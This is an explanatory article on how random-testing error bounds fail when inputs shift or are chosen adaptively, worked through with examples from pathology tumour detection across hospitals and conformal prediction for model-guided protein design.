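# When test inputs are not drawn at random: adaptive users, shifted inputs and agents that shape what they see

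## What a random test proves and what it assumes

Random testing is a standard way to find out how often a system fails. A tester draws inputs at random from the population the system will meet in use, runs the system on them and counts the failures. A short calculation turns that count into an upper limit on the system's flaw rate, the probability that it fails on an input drawn from a stated distribution. The tester doesn't need to understand how the system works inside, which makes the method attractive for software that learns from data. Testers still use it for the newest systems. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats pre-release testing of an AI agent as a series of sessions, each starting from a task drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

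The calculation assumes that the inputs a system receives in use arise the same way as the test inputs, and for many AI systems they don't. A hospital may replace its scanner, a user may search for a question that the system gets wrong, or a small steering error may put a car where no test drive went. In such cases the test result may still be accurate, but the limit on the flaw rate no longer applies to the inputs the system now receives.

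### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the system has flaw rate p and passes all n tests. Each test had probability 1 − p of passing. If the draws are independent, meaning that no draw affects another, these probabilities multiply, and the chance of a clean run was

(1 − p)^n.

For a large p, this chance is tiny. The tester chooses a chance too small to accept, usually 5%, and rules out every flaw rate that would make a clean run less likely than that. The largest remaining rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, uses the inequality (1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn) to get a simpler bound, which is that p is at most ln(1/δ)/n with confidence 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the logarithm is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has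 had. It was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

A system with a flaw rate of exactly 0.1% would pass 3,000 tests without a flaw with probability 0.999^3000, or 4.97%. Because this is below 5%, 3,000 clean tests give a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the flaw rate. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates the exact minimum as 2,995 tests; a bound of 1% takes 299 and a bound of 10% takes 29. Each tenfold improvement requires about ten times as many tests, so a bound of one in a million needs about three million clean tests.

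The 95% describes the test procedure. A system with a flaw rate above 0.1% gets through 3,000 tests without a failure less than one time in twenty. The probability that this particular system is good also depends on how common bad systems are, so it need not be 95%. The 0.1% is not an estimate of the flaw rate either, because a system with a flaw rate ten times lower would pass 74% of the time and a perfect one would always pass. At a million requests a day, the clean test is compatible with about a thousand failures daily.

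### Tests with some failures

One failure among the 3,000 raises the exact bound to about 0.16%, and three failures raise it to about 0.26%. For a formula that covers every case, statisticians use Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Given n independent results, each between 0 and 1, the probability that the true average exceeds the observed average by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, for k failures in n tests and with confidence at least 1 − δ,

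p ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Langford gives the example of a forecaster who always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. With 90% confidence, the two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate between 26% and 50%, while an exact calculation from the binomial distribution puts it between 30% and 47%. The gap is proportionally much larger when failures are rare. For zero failures in 3,000 tests, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 2.2%, while the zero-failure bound is 0.1%, because the margin that Hoeffding's inequality adds to the observed rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests. Langford therefore recommends the exact calculation. He also warns against the common shortcut of taking the observed rate plus or minus two standard deviations, because after a run with no failures the estimated standard deviation is zero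 and the shortcut gives an error rate of exactly zero.

Requiring zero failures can reject a system that meets the permitted flaw rate. If the permitted rate is 0.1% and the true rate is 0.05%, the system gets through 3,000 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses a longer test that tolerates some failures when the true rate is about half the permitted one. For a permitted rate of 0.1%, its interval formula gives roughly 7,700 tests.

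### Where the assumptions enter

Giving every test the same probability of passing, 1 − p, treats the system as fixed and the input as random. This is valid only if the developer froze the system without knowing the test inputs. A developer who repairs every failure the test reveals and then reruns the same 3,000 inputs will get a clean run whatever the flaw rate is. Choosing among versions causes a similar problem that is harder to notice. If a developer tries a hundred versions on one test set, each with a flaw rate just over 0.1%, about five will pass by luck, and whichever of those goes on sale will have a false bound on its flaw rate. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) accounts for developers who have tuned a system's parameters to pass a zero-failure test.

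The tester also has to fix n in advance. Someone who restarts the count after each failure will eventually see 3,000 clean tests in a row. With a flaw rate of 0.2%, this takes about 200,000 tests on average. Developers watch results come in and stop when they look good, so Li and colleagues replace the fixed-n calculation with a bound that holds at every point in the test simultaneously. Instead of the overall flaw rate, their bound limits the probability that the next session brings a kind of failure nobody has yet seen, on the grounds that developers can patch the kinds they know.

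Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the draws are independent. If the 3,000 inputs are really 30 tasks in a hundred wordings each, and the system gets all wordings of a task right or all of them wrong, the tester has only 30 independent draws and the bound is about 10%. The tester can't tell from a run without failures whether the inputs were grouped this way. Langford calls independent drawing from the distribution the "only unverifiable assumption" in his model, and his own weather example meets it only approximately, for days that are far apart.

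Applying the result to later use requires that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Together with independence, this condition is called i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). The flaw rate p depends on both the system and the distribution, so a new distribution means a new p, even if the system is unchanged. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) explain that random testing works for any model, with no assumption about its structure, but that good performance under one distribution guarantees nothing under others. They prove that for m unrelated environments the number of tests must grow in proportion to m. Where environments overlap, one test can serve several of them if the tester reweights the results by density ratios, which measure how much more likely an input is in one environment than in another.

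### Finding one failure and repeating it

A flaw rate is the total probability of all the inputs on which a system fails, so it doesn't show which inputs those are. Wu and colleagues turn this into an impossibility theorem. In their setting, a system is either flawless or wrong on a single block of consecutive inputs at a random position, and the tester can't tell which until a test input falls inside the block. If each input is a string of 40 bits and the block holds about a thousand of them, 270 million tries have at most one chance in four of hitting it, however cleverly the tester picks them. This is consistent with the zero-failure bound, because under uniform random draws the block has a probability of about one in a billion, and a user whose inputs are drawn that way would almost never hit it.

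A user who knows which inputs a system gets wrong can make it fail every time. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, analyzes a simple strategy called the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the system makes a mistake and then keeps resubmitting that input. If the system's error rate is p, finding the first mistake takes 1/p tries on average. That is about 50 tries for an image classifier that errs on 2% of CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 10,000 test photographs. If the attacker may submit 10,000 inputs, the classifier gets 99.51% of them wrong. A system with an error rate of 0.1% would still fail on about 90% of 10,000 submissions. Lowering the error rate delays the attacker, but for any rate above zero, the share of failures approaches 100% as the submissions continue.

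Whether anyone can search like this depends on the setting. In one of Goodfellow's examples, an intruder wears patterned glasses to fool the face recognition at a guarded entrance. Every failed attempt risks arrest, so a low error rate deters the intruder, unless they can buy a copy of the software and search at home. Someone who uploads faked images to a detector from anonymous accounts risks nothing by failing and needs only one image to pass.

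Giving random answers helps only partly, because if the most likely answer to some input is wrong, repeating that input still produces errors at least half the time. Goodfellow's toy defence is a system that remembers every input and declines to answer repeats, which reduces the attacker's success rate to the ordinary flaw rate or below. He acknowledges that honest users repeat each other's queries, that exact matching misses slight variations, and that an attacker with a copy of the model can collect thousands of different failures beforehand. He concludes that any fixed model stays exploitable and that models will have to keep changing during use. But the zero-failure bound applies only to the system as it was when tested, so it does not cover later changes. Goodfellow concedes that nobody could yet verify in advance that a training algorithm will keep producing reliable updates.

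### How inputs stop being random draws

The same article sorts attacks by which half of "i.i.d." they violate. Most research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, concerns attacks that violate "identically distributed". The attacker draws natural images at random and distorts each one separately, so the images follow a new distribution but remain independent of each other. Resubmitting a known failure violates "independent", since the later inputs are copies of an earlier one that worked. Defences against distortion do little against repetition, because an attacker can resubmit any natural input that the system gets wrong.

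Goodfellow's distinction is useful, but it leaves out what causes the change, and the available remedies depend heavily on the cause. Sometimes inputs drift for reasons unrelated to the system. For example, the patients at a new hospital may be older, but nobody chose them because they would be hard for a diagnostic model. The draws may still be independent, and data about the new patients can do much to correct the old result.

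When someone chooses inputs with knowledge of the system, those inputs are more likely than randomly drawn ones to trigger its errors. An opponent may train against the system, or an engineer may search for the designs that a model rates most highly, which tend to include the ones it overrates. The flaw rate in use can then be close to 1, even though the test was sound for the old distribution. *R-BED* argues that the rate of misuse attempts also depends on the system and its safeguards, so test results hold only for the version tested and the effort that the testers put in.

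Choices made during the test can also interfere with it. The supplier of the data may see which items the tester has sampled so far, or an auditor may pick each test based on the last result. The n results are then no longer n independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the evidence is in doubt even before anyone extends it to later use.

Finally, a system's own outputs can determine its next inputs, even without an opponent. A self-driving car that steers a little too far left gets a view of the road that was absent from the test, and may steer worse as a result.

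### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

Computer scientists analyse such situations by imagining an adversary and specifying what it may see. The standard terms go back to work on online algorithms, which must answer each request before the next one arrives. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) defines an oblivious adversary as one that writes down the whole sequence of requests in advance. It may know the algorithm, but not the random choices the algorithm will make. An adaptive adversary picks each request after seeing the answers to the earlier ones. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) gives weather prediction as an example of the oblivious setting and competition with other traders in the stock market as an example of the adaptive one.

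Neither term requires malice. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, call an adversary oblivious if the learner's loss in each round depends only on its current action, and they treat the cost of switching actions as a mild form of adaptivity. By that definition, a road is adaptive too, because a bad turn of the wheel changes how it looks afterwards.

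The two adversaries differ in strength only when the algorithm uses randomness, because anyone who knows a deterministic algorithm can work out its answers beforehand. With randomness the gap can be wide. Ben-David and colleagues cite the problem of a computer with fast memory for K pages, which must decide which page to drop when a new one comes in. No deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than K times the minimum number of page loads possible in hindsight. Against an oblivious adversary, a randomised rule reduces that factor to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which for 100 pages is about 5.2 instead of 100. But they prove that randomness gives no advantage against the strongest adaptive adversary, which can also serve its own requests optimally once it knows the whole sequence.

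The randomness in a random test comes from the tester's draw. A dishonest developer may know the method and the number of tests and may hide flaws anywhere in the system. As long as the flaws are hidden before the draw, a flaw rate above 0.1% will still go undetected in 3,000 draws less than 5% of the time. The zero-failure bound therefore holds against an oblivious adversary, one who cannot react to the draws. That guarantee does not extend to someone who sees the draws as they happen. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) constructs a case in which a small random sample represents any fixed body of data well, but a supplier who adapts the data to the draws so far can make the sample badly unrepresentative.

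## A tumour detector moved to a new hospital

Inputs can change without anyone choosing them. To look for cancer, a pathology laboratory cuts tissue into thin slices, stains them to make the cells visible, and scans the glass slides into images. Dyes and scanners differ between laboratories, so the same tissue can look pinker in one hospital and more purple in another, but the colours don't affect whether it contains a tumour. This is called covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes between test and use while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, write the joint distribution of inputs and answers as the probability of an input multiplied by the probability of each answer given that input. Under covariate shift, only the first factor changes.

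Researchers can isolate the effect of the scanner almost completely by scanning the same specimens on several machines, as in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025). A move to another hospital usually changes the staining and the patients as well.

### The Camelyon17 benchmark

The best-known measurement of such a move comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts. In one of them, Camelyon17, a model classifies small square images of lymph-node tissue, called patches, by whether the centre contains breast cancer that has spread. The patches come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues trained on three hospitals, used a fourth to choose settings, and tested on the fifth, which they picked because its images looked the most distinctive. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing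 would score 50%.

Over ten training runs, a standard image network averaged 93.2% accuracy on held-back patches from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Its error rate rose from 6.8% on the held-back patches to 29.7% at the fifth hospital. If the 33,560 held-back patches had been independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality would have put the error rate below 7.5% with 95% confidence, about a quarter of the rate at the fifth hospital.

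The comparison is not perfectly fair. The held-back patches came from the same 30 slides as the training patches, which raises the model's accuracy on them, and the fifth hospital's tissue might be harder to classify. To check whether harder tissue explained the drop, Koh and colleagues moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, closing about half of the gap, so unfamiliar images caused much of the drop. Three training methods meant to make models robust to such shifts all scored below ordinary training at the fifth hospital.

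These results are now mostly of historical interest, although the original recipe still behaves the same way. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeats the recipe with twice as many passes through the training data and reports 96.6% accuracy at familiar hospitals, compared with 78.7% and 67.3% at the two new ones.

### Newer models and the hospital's signature

The network in that experiment learned from 30 slides. Developers now usually start from a pathology foundation model, which has already been trained on very many unlabelled slides. The model converts each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small classifier makes the diagnosis from those numbers.

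This works much better on Camelyon17. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) trained a simple classifier at one hospital and tested it at another, for eight foundation models and all 20 ordered pairs of hospitals. Average AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen tumour patch scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general-purpose image model, to 0.996 for Virchow2, a model trained on pathology slides. Guessing would give 0.5.

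The embeddings nevertheless strongly reflect which hospital an image came from. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined the 50 nearest neighbours of each of 2,000 patches, covering five cancer types and five medical centres, in the embeddings of ten models. Virchow2 was the only model in which neighbours shared a patch's cancer type more often than its centre, by a ratio of 1.2 to 1. With embeddings from another model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre 99.3% of the time but the cancer type only 83% of the time. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 got the cancer type wrong, the closest misleading neighbour came from the patch's own centre in over 95% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

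Later work with more models confirms the pattern. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) found robustness deficits in all 20 models they tested in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. Corrections applied after training reduced the risk of serious diagnostic errors but did not remove it. *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*, from analytica-world, describes a case from this work in which a model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy samples.

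In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested whether each Camelyon patch lay closer to patches with the same diagnosis from other centres or to patches with the opposite diagnosis from the same centre. Depending on the model, between 9% and 99% of patches were at least as close to those with the opposite diagnosis. Models that did badly on this comparison tended to lose more accuracy when centre and diagnosis were correlated in the training data.

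A model can have the hospital's signature in its embeddings without using it, so Koyun's good transfer results don't contradict these findings. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours and also reports encouraging robustness, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

But a high AUROC does not establish a low flaw rate, because it depends only on how a model ranks patches. If a new scanner raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but a fixed cut-off will flag healthy tissue as tumour. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study of identical slides in which the scanner changed how well the models' predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes, while AUROC stayed largely stable.

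### Weighting the test results

If the tester knows how the mix of inputs will change, the old test results can still give the new flaw rate. Write p(x) for the probability of input x in the test, q(x) for its probability in use, and ℓ(x) for the chance that the system fails on it. Then

flaw rate in use = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(x).

The fraction q(x)/p(x) is the density ratio between use and test. The last sum is an average over the test distribution, so the tester can estimate it by multiplying each test result by its density ratio and averaging. This method, called importance weighting, assumes covariate shift, because ℓ(x) must be the same in the test and in use.

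Suppose a tester has 10,000 slides, nearly all from an old scanner, and the hospital then switches to a new scanner for most of its work.

| | Share of test | Share in use | Density ratio | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 98% | 40% | 0.41 | 1% |
| New scanner | 2% | 60% | 30 | 20% |

The tester can expect 98 failures among the 9,800 old-scanner slides and 40 among the 200 new-scanner slides, which gives a test error of 1.38%. The error rate in use is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.4%, about nine times as high. With weighting, each old-scanner failure counts as 0.41 and each new-scanner failure as 30, which gives 1,240 failures in 10,000, or the same 12.4%.

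The answer is right on average, but it rests mainly on 200 slides. A standard way to express the loss of precision is the effective sample size, the number of unweighted results that would be equally informative. If each result has variance s², the mean of m unweighted results has variance s²/m. With n results and weights w that average 1, the variance is s² times the average of w², divided by n. Setting the two equal gives

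effective sample size = n / (average of w²).

In the example, the average of w² is 0.98 × 0.41² + 0.02 × 30², or about 18.2, so the 10,000 weighted slides give an estimate about as precise as 550 unweighted ones would. Even 550 is too high, because the formula assumes that failures are no more common among heavily weighted slides, and here they are twenty times as common. A direct calculation puts the standard error of the 12.4% at 1.9 percentage points, about the same as for 300 slides drawn from the new mix.

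### When the weights are only estimates

The hospital may not know exactly how many slides each scanner will handle. If the tester expects the new scanner to supply 50% of slides and it supplies 60%, the weighted estimate is 10.5% instead of 12.4%. If the true and estimated weights both average 1, the estimate is off by at most half the average absolute error in the weights. Taufiq and colleagues' method gives a range of answers that should contain the true one with, say, 90% probability. They extend a result from earlier work on covariate shift to show that using estimated weights lowers this guaranteed probability by the same amount, half the average absolute error in the weights.

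Using one weight per scanner also assumes that slides from a given scanner are equally difficult in the test and in use. If the new hospital has older patients or thicker tissue sections, and these differences affect the errors, the weights have to account for them too.

Weighting by the whole image would avoid this assumption, but images from different hospitals may overlap too little. Suppose a classifier can tell which of two hospitals an image came from, and is right for 99% of the images from each. The images it assigns to the new hospital make up 99% of the images seen in use but only 1% of the test images, so their density ratio averages 99. Ten thousand test images then have an effective sample size of about 100 at most. This degree of separation is realistic, since in the experiments by Grisi and colleagues a nearest-neighbour rule identified the medical centre of Camelyon patches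 with a balanced accuracy of 91% to 100%, depending on the model.

One response is to make the model less sensitive to the scanner, so that the tester has fewer differences to correct for. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* trained seven foundation models to give matching embeddings to the same tissue under different scanners and stains. The models were scored on a robustness index from 0 to 1, where 1 means that diagnosis completely outweighs medical centre in determining which embeddings are close together. Their scores rose from 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. However, several models became worse calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies less well.

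### A bound that needs only the largest ratio

Sometimes a tester can't say how likely each input will be in use, but can defend a limit on how much any of them will gain. If the density ratio never exceeds some number B, then

flaw rate in use = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(x) ≤ B · Σ p(x) ℓ(x) = B × tested flaw rate.

In the scanner example, B is 30, so the bound is 30 × 1.38% = 41.4%. The true rate of 12.4% is far lower because most of the test failures were on slides from the old scanner, which become rarer in use. The bound is exact only when every failure falls on inputs whose density ratio equals B, but it can be calculated without knowing where the failures are. It also holds if someone shifts the inputs towards the failures on purpose, or if the model influences which inputs it gets, as long as no input becomes more than B times as likely.

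Multiplying the zero-failure bound by B gives a limit on the flaw rate in use. After 3,000 clean tests, the 95% limit on the tested flaw rate is 0.1%, which becomes 3% in use if B is 30. To lower the limit in use to 0.1%, the tester would need about 90,000 clean tests. If all 10,000 slides in the scanner example had passed, the limit would have been 0.03% on the tested rate and 0.9% in use. Counting only the 200 slides from the new scanner gives nearly the same figure, because 200 clean slides limit that scanner's error rate to 1.5% and the scanner supplies 60% of the slides in use.

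### Inputs that never occurred in the test

If the test had contained no slides from the new scanner, p(x) would be zero for such slides, so the density ratio would be infinite and no finite B would exist. Importance weighting would have no results from that scanner to multiply, however large the test was. Taufiq and colleagues therefore require that anything possible in use also be possible in the original data, a condition called absolute continuity.

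With 10,000 slides from the old scanner alone, the tester would learn that the detector's error rate on that scanner is about 1%. Old-scanner slides make up 40% of use, so they contribute 0.4 percentage points to the flaw rate. The detector could be right on all of the remaining 60% or wrong on all of them, so the flaw rate in use is between 0.4% and 60.4%. Many analysts rescale their weights to average 1, which would hide this uncertainty here because every weight would become 1 and the estimate would be 1%.

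Camelyon17 comes close to this situation, since the fifth hospital is missing from both the training data and the held-back patches. A tester can treat that hospital's images as covered by the test only by assuming that some difference, such as stain colour, doesn't matter to the model. The 70.3% accuracy shows how badly that assumption can fail. Good results at one unfamiliar hospital don't justify the assumption for the next, since the same models did much better at the fourth hospital than at the fifth.

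### When the correct answers change too

Suppose that the new hospital has the same scanner, stain and patients, but its pathologists count as tumour the tiny clusters of tumour cells that the old hospital ignored. Every image is as likely as before, so every density ratio is 1 and weighting changes nothing. If the two definitions disagree on 5% of images, a detector that was perfect at the old hospital is wrong 5% of the time at the new one. The chance of failure ℓ(x) has changed, and the weighting formula has no term for that. Nobody could detect the change by comparing the two hospitals' images.

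A change in how common the disease is can have a similar effect. An ambiguous patch is more likely to be tumour in a hospital that sees more cancer, so the probability of tumour given the image differs between hospitals even if everyone agrees on definitions. Koh et al. and Koyun both kept tumour patches at half of the total, so their results don't reflect this effect.

Koyun also tested classifiers across tasks with different definitions, for example training on tumour against normal lymph node and testing on two kinds of bowel polyp. The average AUROC fell to about 0.5. The tissue changed along with the definition, so the experiment doesn't isolate the definition's effect. Adding labelled training data worsened the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies in 28 of 32 combinations of model and task pair, compared with 10 of 160 for the hospital pairs. Koyun links this to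 poor transfer in general, because it also happened in most of the hospital combinations with low AUROC.

Weighting can handle changed answers when the tester knows how they changed. Taufiq and colleagues study decision systems such as recommenders, where a new policy shows the same users different items and so changes how they respond. They can calculate weights that depend on both the user and the response because they know the new policy and can estimate from past records how responses depend on the item. Unlabelled slides contain no comparable information about how a hospital's pathologists define a tumour.

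The tester can get that information by having those pathologists label some slides. In the scanner example, about 300 slides drawn at random from the new mix would give as precise an estimate as the 10,000 weighted ones, and the tester would need no density ratio. The sample would also reflect the scanners and definitions the hospital uses. It would have to consist of separate slides, though, because thousands of patches from ten slides are not independent draws.

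## A protein model that chooses the inputs it will be judged on

Protein engineers often let a model choose the inputs on which they must then trust it. An engineer measures a property of a few hundred protein variants, such as how brightly they glow, and trains a model to predict it from the protein's sequence of amino acids. The engineer then searches for a new sequence with a predicted value higher than any measured so far, and makes that protein in the laboratory. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call the measured property "fitness", whatever it is.

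Laboratory work is expensive, so the engineer wants to know how far to trust the prediction before testing a protein. The fitness of a given sequence doesn't depend on who proposed it, so only the distribution of sequences changes, which makes this a kind of covariate shift. But the new inputs also depend on the old data. With different measurements, the engineer would have trained a different model and proposed different proteins. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift. The training data are drawn independently from one distribution and determine a second distribution, from which the test input is drawn.

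### Why the search finds optimistic errors

Suppose the model's errors on held-out proteins follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The engineer scores 1,000 candidates, each with a true fitness of exactly 1. The highest prediction will be about 1.65 on average, an error of 0.65, which is more than three times the held-out standard deviation. The error is this large because the engineer chose the protein with the largest overestimate, while the held-out figure describes proteins picked at random.

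Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the search worthwhile. If true fitness also varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the errors, the highest prediction will be about 0.92 above the average candidate. Half of that is real improvement and half is error. The noisier the model, the larger the share of the predicted gain that is error.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) stress that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased on average, because selection creates the bias. Repeated searching makes it worse, since each round can move further from the data on which the model was reliable.

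### Conformal prediction for ordinary data

The engineer can ask for a range around each prediction that contains the true fitness with, say, 90% probability, instead of a single error rate. Conformal prediction produces such ranges for any model, even an inaccurate one. The simplest version needs some measured proteins that the model was not trained on. Suppose there are 99 of them, and a hundredth protein, not yet measured, comes from the same source.

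The engineer first gives each of the 99 proteins a score, usually the absolute difference between its predicted and measured fitness. If nothing distinguishes the hundredth protein from the others, its unknown score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. It is among them exactly when it is no larger than the 90th smallest known score. If that known score is 0.3, the hundredth protein's predicted fitness plus or minus 0.3 contains its true fitness with 90% probability.

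The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the hundred proteins is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Of the 100! orderings, 99! put any particular protein last, so each protein had a chance of 99!/100!, or 1 in 100, of being the unmeasured one.

An engineer with only 96 measurements can't easily spare any for this purpose. Full conformal prediction uses all of them for both training and scoring. For each value y in a grid, the engineer adds the new protein to the data with fitness y and scores every protein with a model trained on all the others. If the new protein's score is not unusually high, y goes into the prediction set. When y is the true value, the proteins are exchangeable, so the prediction set includes it at least 90% of the time.

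The 90%, called the coverage, is an average over data sets and new proteins, so it can hide large differences. *Beyond Heuristics* (2026), which applies the method to chemicals, warns that the ranges may contain the true value too often for drug-like compounds and too rarely for environmental contaminants while the overall coverage looks right.

### Weights that depend on the data set

A designed protein is not exchangeable with the training proteins, because the engineer chose it after a model trained on them predicted a high value for it. Swapping it with a dim training protein would make the dim one the designed protein, and the engineer would have been much less likely to choose that one. The possible orderings of the proteins are therefore not equally probable, so the designed protein's score is not equally likely to have each rank.

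The engineer can still calculate how probable the orderings are. Let p(x) be the probability of sequence x in the training distribution, and let q(x; D) be the probability of designing x after training on data set D. Take the n training proteins together with the designed one, assigned a candidate fitness y. Write D₋ᵢ for all of these except protein i. The probability that protein i was the designed one and the rest were training data is proportional to

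q(xᵢ; D₋ᵢ) · ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ p(xⱼ) · ∏ⱼ P(yⱼ | xⱼ) = [q(xᵢ; D₋ᵢ) / p(xᵢ)] · ∏ⱼ p(xⱼ) P(yⱼ | xⱼ).

The final product runs over all the proteins and is the same for every i, so it cancels when the engineer compares them. This leaves a density ratio for each protein. The engineer rescales these ratios to add up to 1 and uses them as weights in the ranking. The value y stays in the set unless the scores below the new protein's already hold 90% of the total weight. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary method.

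In the hospital example, every slide from a given scanner had the same density ratio, regardless of the test results. Here each protein's ratio comes from a different model, trained without that protein, and changes with y. Fannjiang and colleagues prove that the resulting sets have the stated coverage for any model and any number of training proteins. Like importance weighting, their proof requires absolute continuity.

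With 96 proteins and 111 candidate values, the calculation would require training nearly 10,800 models. For some simple models, including the ridge regression used in the first experiment (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients), 97 are enough because each prediction changes linearly with the candidate value. An engineer with plenty of data can avoid the retraining by holding some out of training. The held-out proteins are independent of the model, so ordinary importance weighting is sufficient.

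The hospital's tester had to estimate the density ratios, but the engineer can often calculate them exactly. The engineer chose the design procedure, and the training sequences often come from a known process such as random mutation, so both probabilities in the ratio can be calculated.

### Glowing proteins and virus shells

To check the coverage, Fannjiang and colleagues needed to know the true fitness of every protein a model might propose. They used a data set in which other researchers had made all 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations of two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions, and measured the brightness of each in red and in blue. The model trained on 96, 192 or 384 of these, chosen at random, and then proposed one new protein. The probability of proposing a sequence was proportional to e^(λ × predicted fitness), so a larger λ favored high predictions more strongly. At λ = 0 every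 sequence was equally likely, while at λ = 6 raising a sequence's predicted fitness by one unit made it about 400 times as likely relative to the others.

For blue brightness, random sequences mostly scored below 0.5, but with λ at 4 or more, a considerable share of the designs reached about 1.5. Over 2,000 trials at each setting, the prediction sets' coverage stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%, so the sets were barely wider than that target required. Even so, with 96 training proteins and λ = 4, or with 96 or 192 and λ = 6, many sets contained the entire range of brightness in the data, so the engineer could not use them to predict which designs would succeed.

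For red brightness, the prediction sets give an engineer a reason not to raise λ above 2, which the predictions alone would not. The average prediction kept improving as λ rose, but beyond λ = 2 the whole prediction set was less often above the brightness of one of the parent proteins.

In the same experiments, Fannjiang and colleagues also tried the simpler weights for ordinary covariate shift, which ignore the feedback and treat the design distribution as if it had been fixed in advance. These weights carry no guarantee here, but they tended to give wider sets that contained the truth more often than required.

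A second experiment used far more data. Adeno-associated viruses can carry genes into patients' cells, but many modified versions fail to assemble a shell around their cargo. Fannjiang and colleagues used measurements of how well about 8.6 million variants assemble this shell, and trained a neural network on all but a million of the variants. They used 10,000 of the rest to build the prediction sets. Coverage was very close to 90% for every λ from 1 to 7. Some sets were infinite, meaning that the method could not rule out any value. Almost none were infinite up to λ = 4, but more than 17% were at λ = 7. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest λ = 4 or 5 as a reasonable compromise.

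### When the set contains everything

The weights can make a set infinite. A value y is excluded only if the scores below the new protein's hold at least 90% of the weight. If the new protein itself has more than 10%, this can't happen, so every y stays in the set, however absurd. With n measured proteins whose density ratios average 1, a design has more than 10% of the weight once its own ratio exceeds n/9, which is about 11 for 96 proteins and about 1,100 for 10,000.

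An engineer who always makes the sequence with the highest prediction will therefore usually learn nothing from the method. None of the training proteins would have been the top choice of a model trained on the others, so their weights are all zero and the new protein gets all the weight. For the method to be useful, the search has to choose sequences partly at random and stay reasonably close to the measured proteins.

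The coverage guarantee still holds in all these cases, because a set that contains every number also contains the right one. Coverage alone is therefore a poor measure of success, and any report of it should include the set sizes.

### Many rounds of design

Engineers usually measure the new protein, add it to the data, retrain and search again, so each input depends on everything before it. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) extend the ranking argument to this case. They show that exchangeability only simplifies the calculation. For any joint probability distribution with a density, a data point's correct weight is the total probability of the orderings that put it last, divided by the total probability of all orderings.

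Using this in the general case requires knowing the joint distribution and adding up far too many terms to compute, since 32 initial proteins and five designed ones have about 10⁴³ orderings. Under repeated feedback covariate shift, the unknown part is the probability of each fitness given its sequence, which cancels as before. The rest comes from the engineer's own search rules. This reduces the sum to about 52 million terms. Prinster and colleagues then approximate the sum by including only the most recent rounds. With two rounds, about 1,300 terms remain, but the exact guarantee no longer applies.

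They tested the approximation on the same fluorescent proteins, starting from 32 measurements with λ = 8. Over five rounds and 1,000 repetitions, the two-round version kept its coverage above the target. Unweighted conformal prediction fell below the target, as did the one-round method of Fannjiang and colleagues in rounds two to four. With a small neural network and ten rounds, the three- and four-round versions also maintained their coverage, but some of their prediction sets were infinite.

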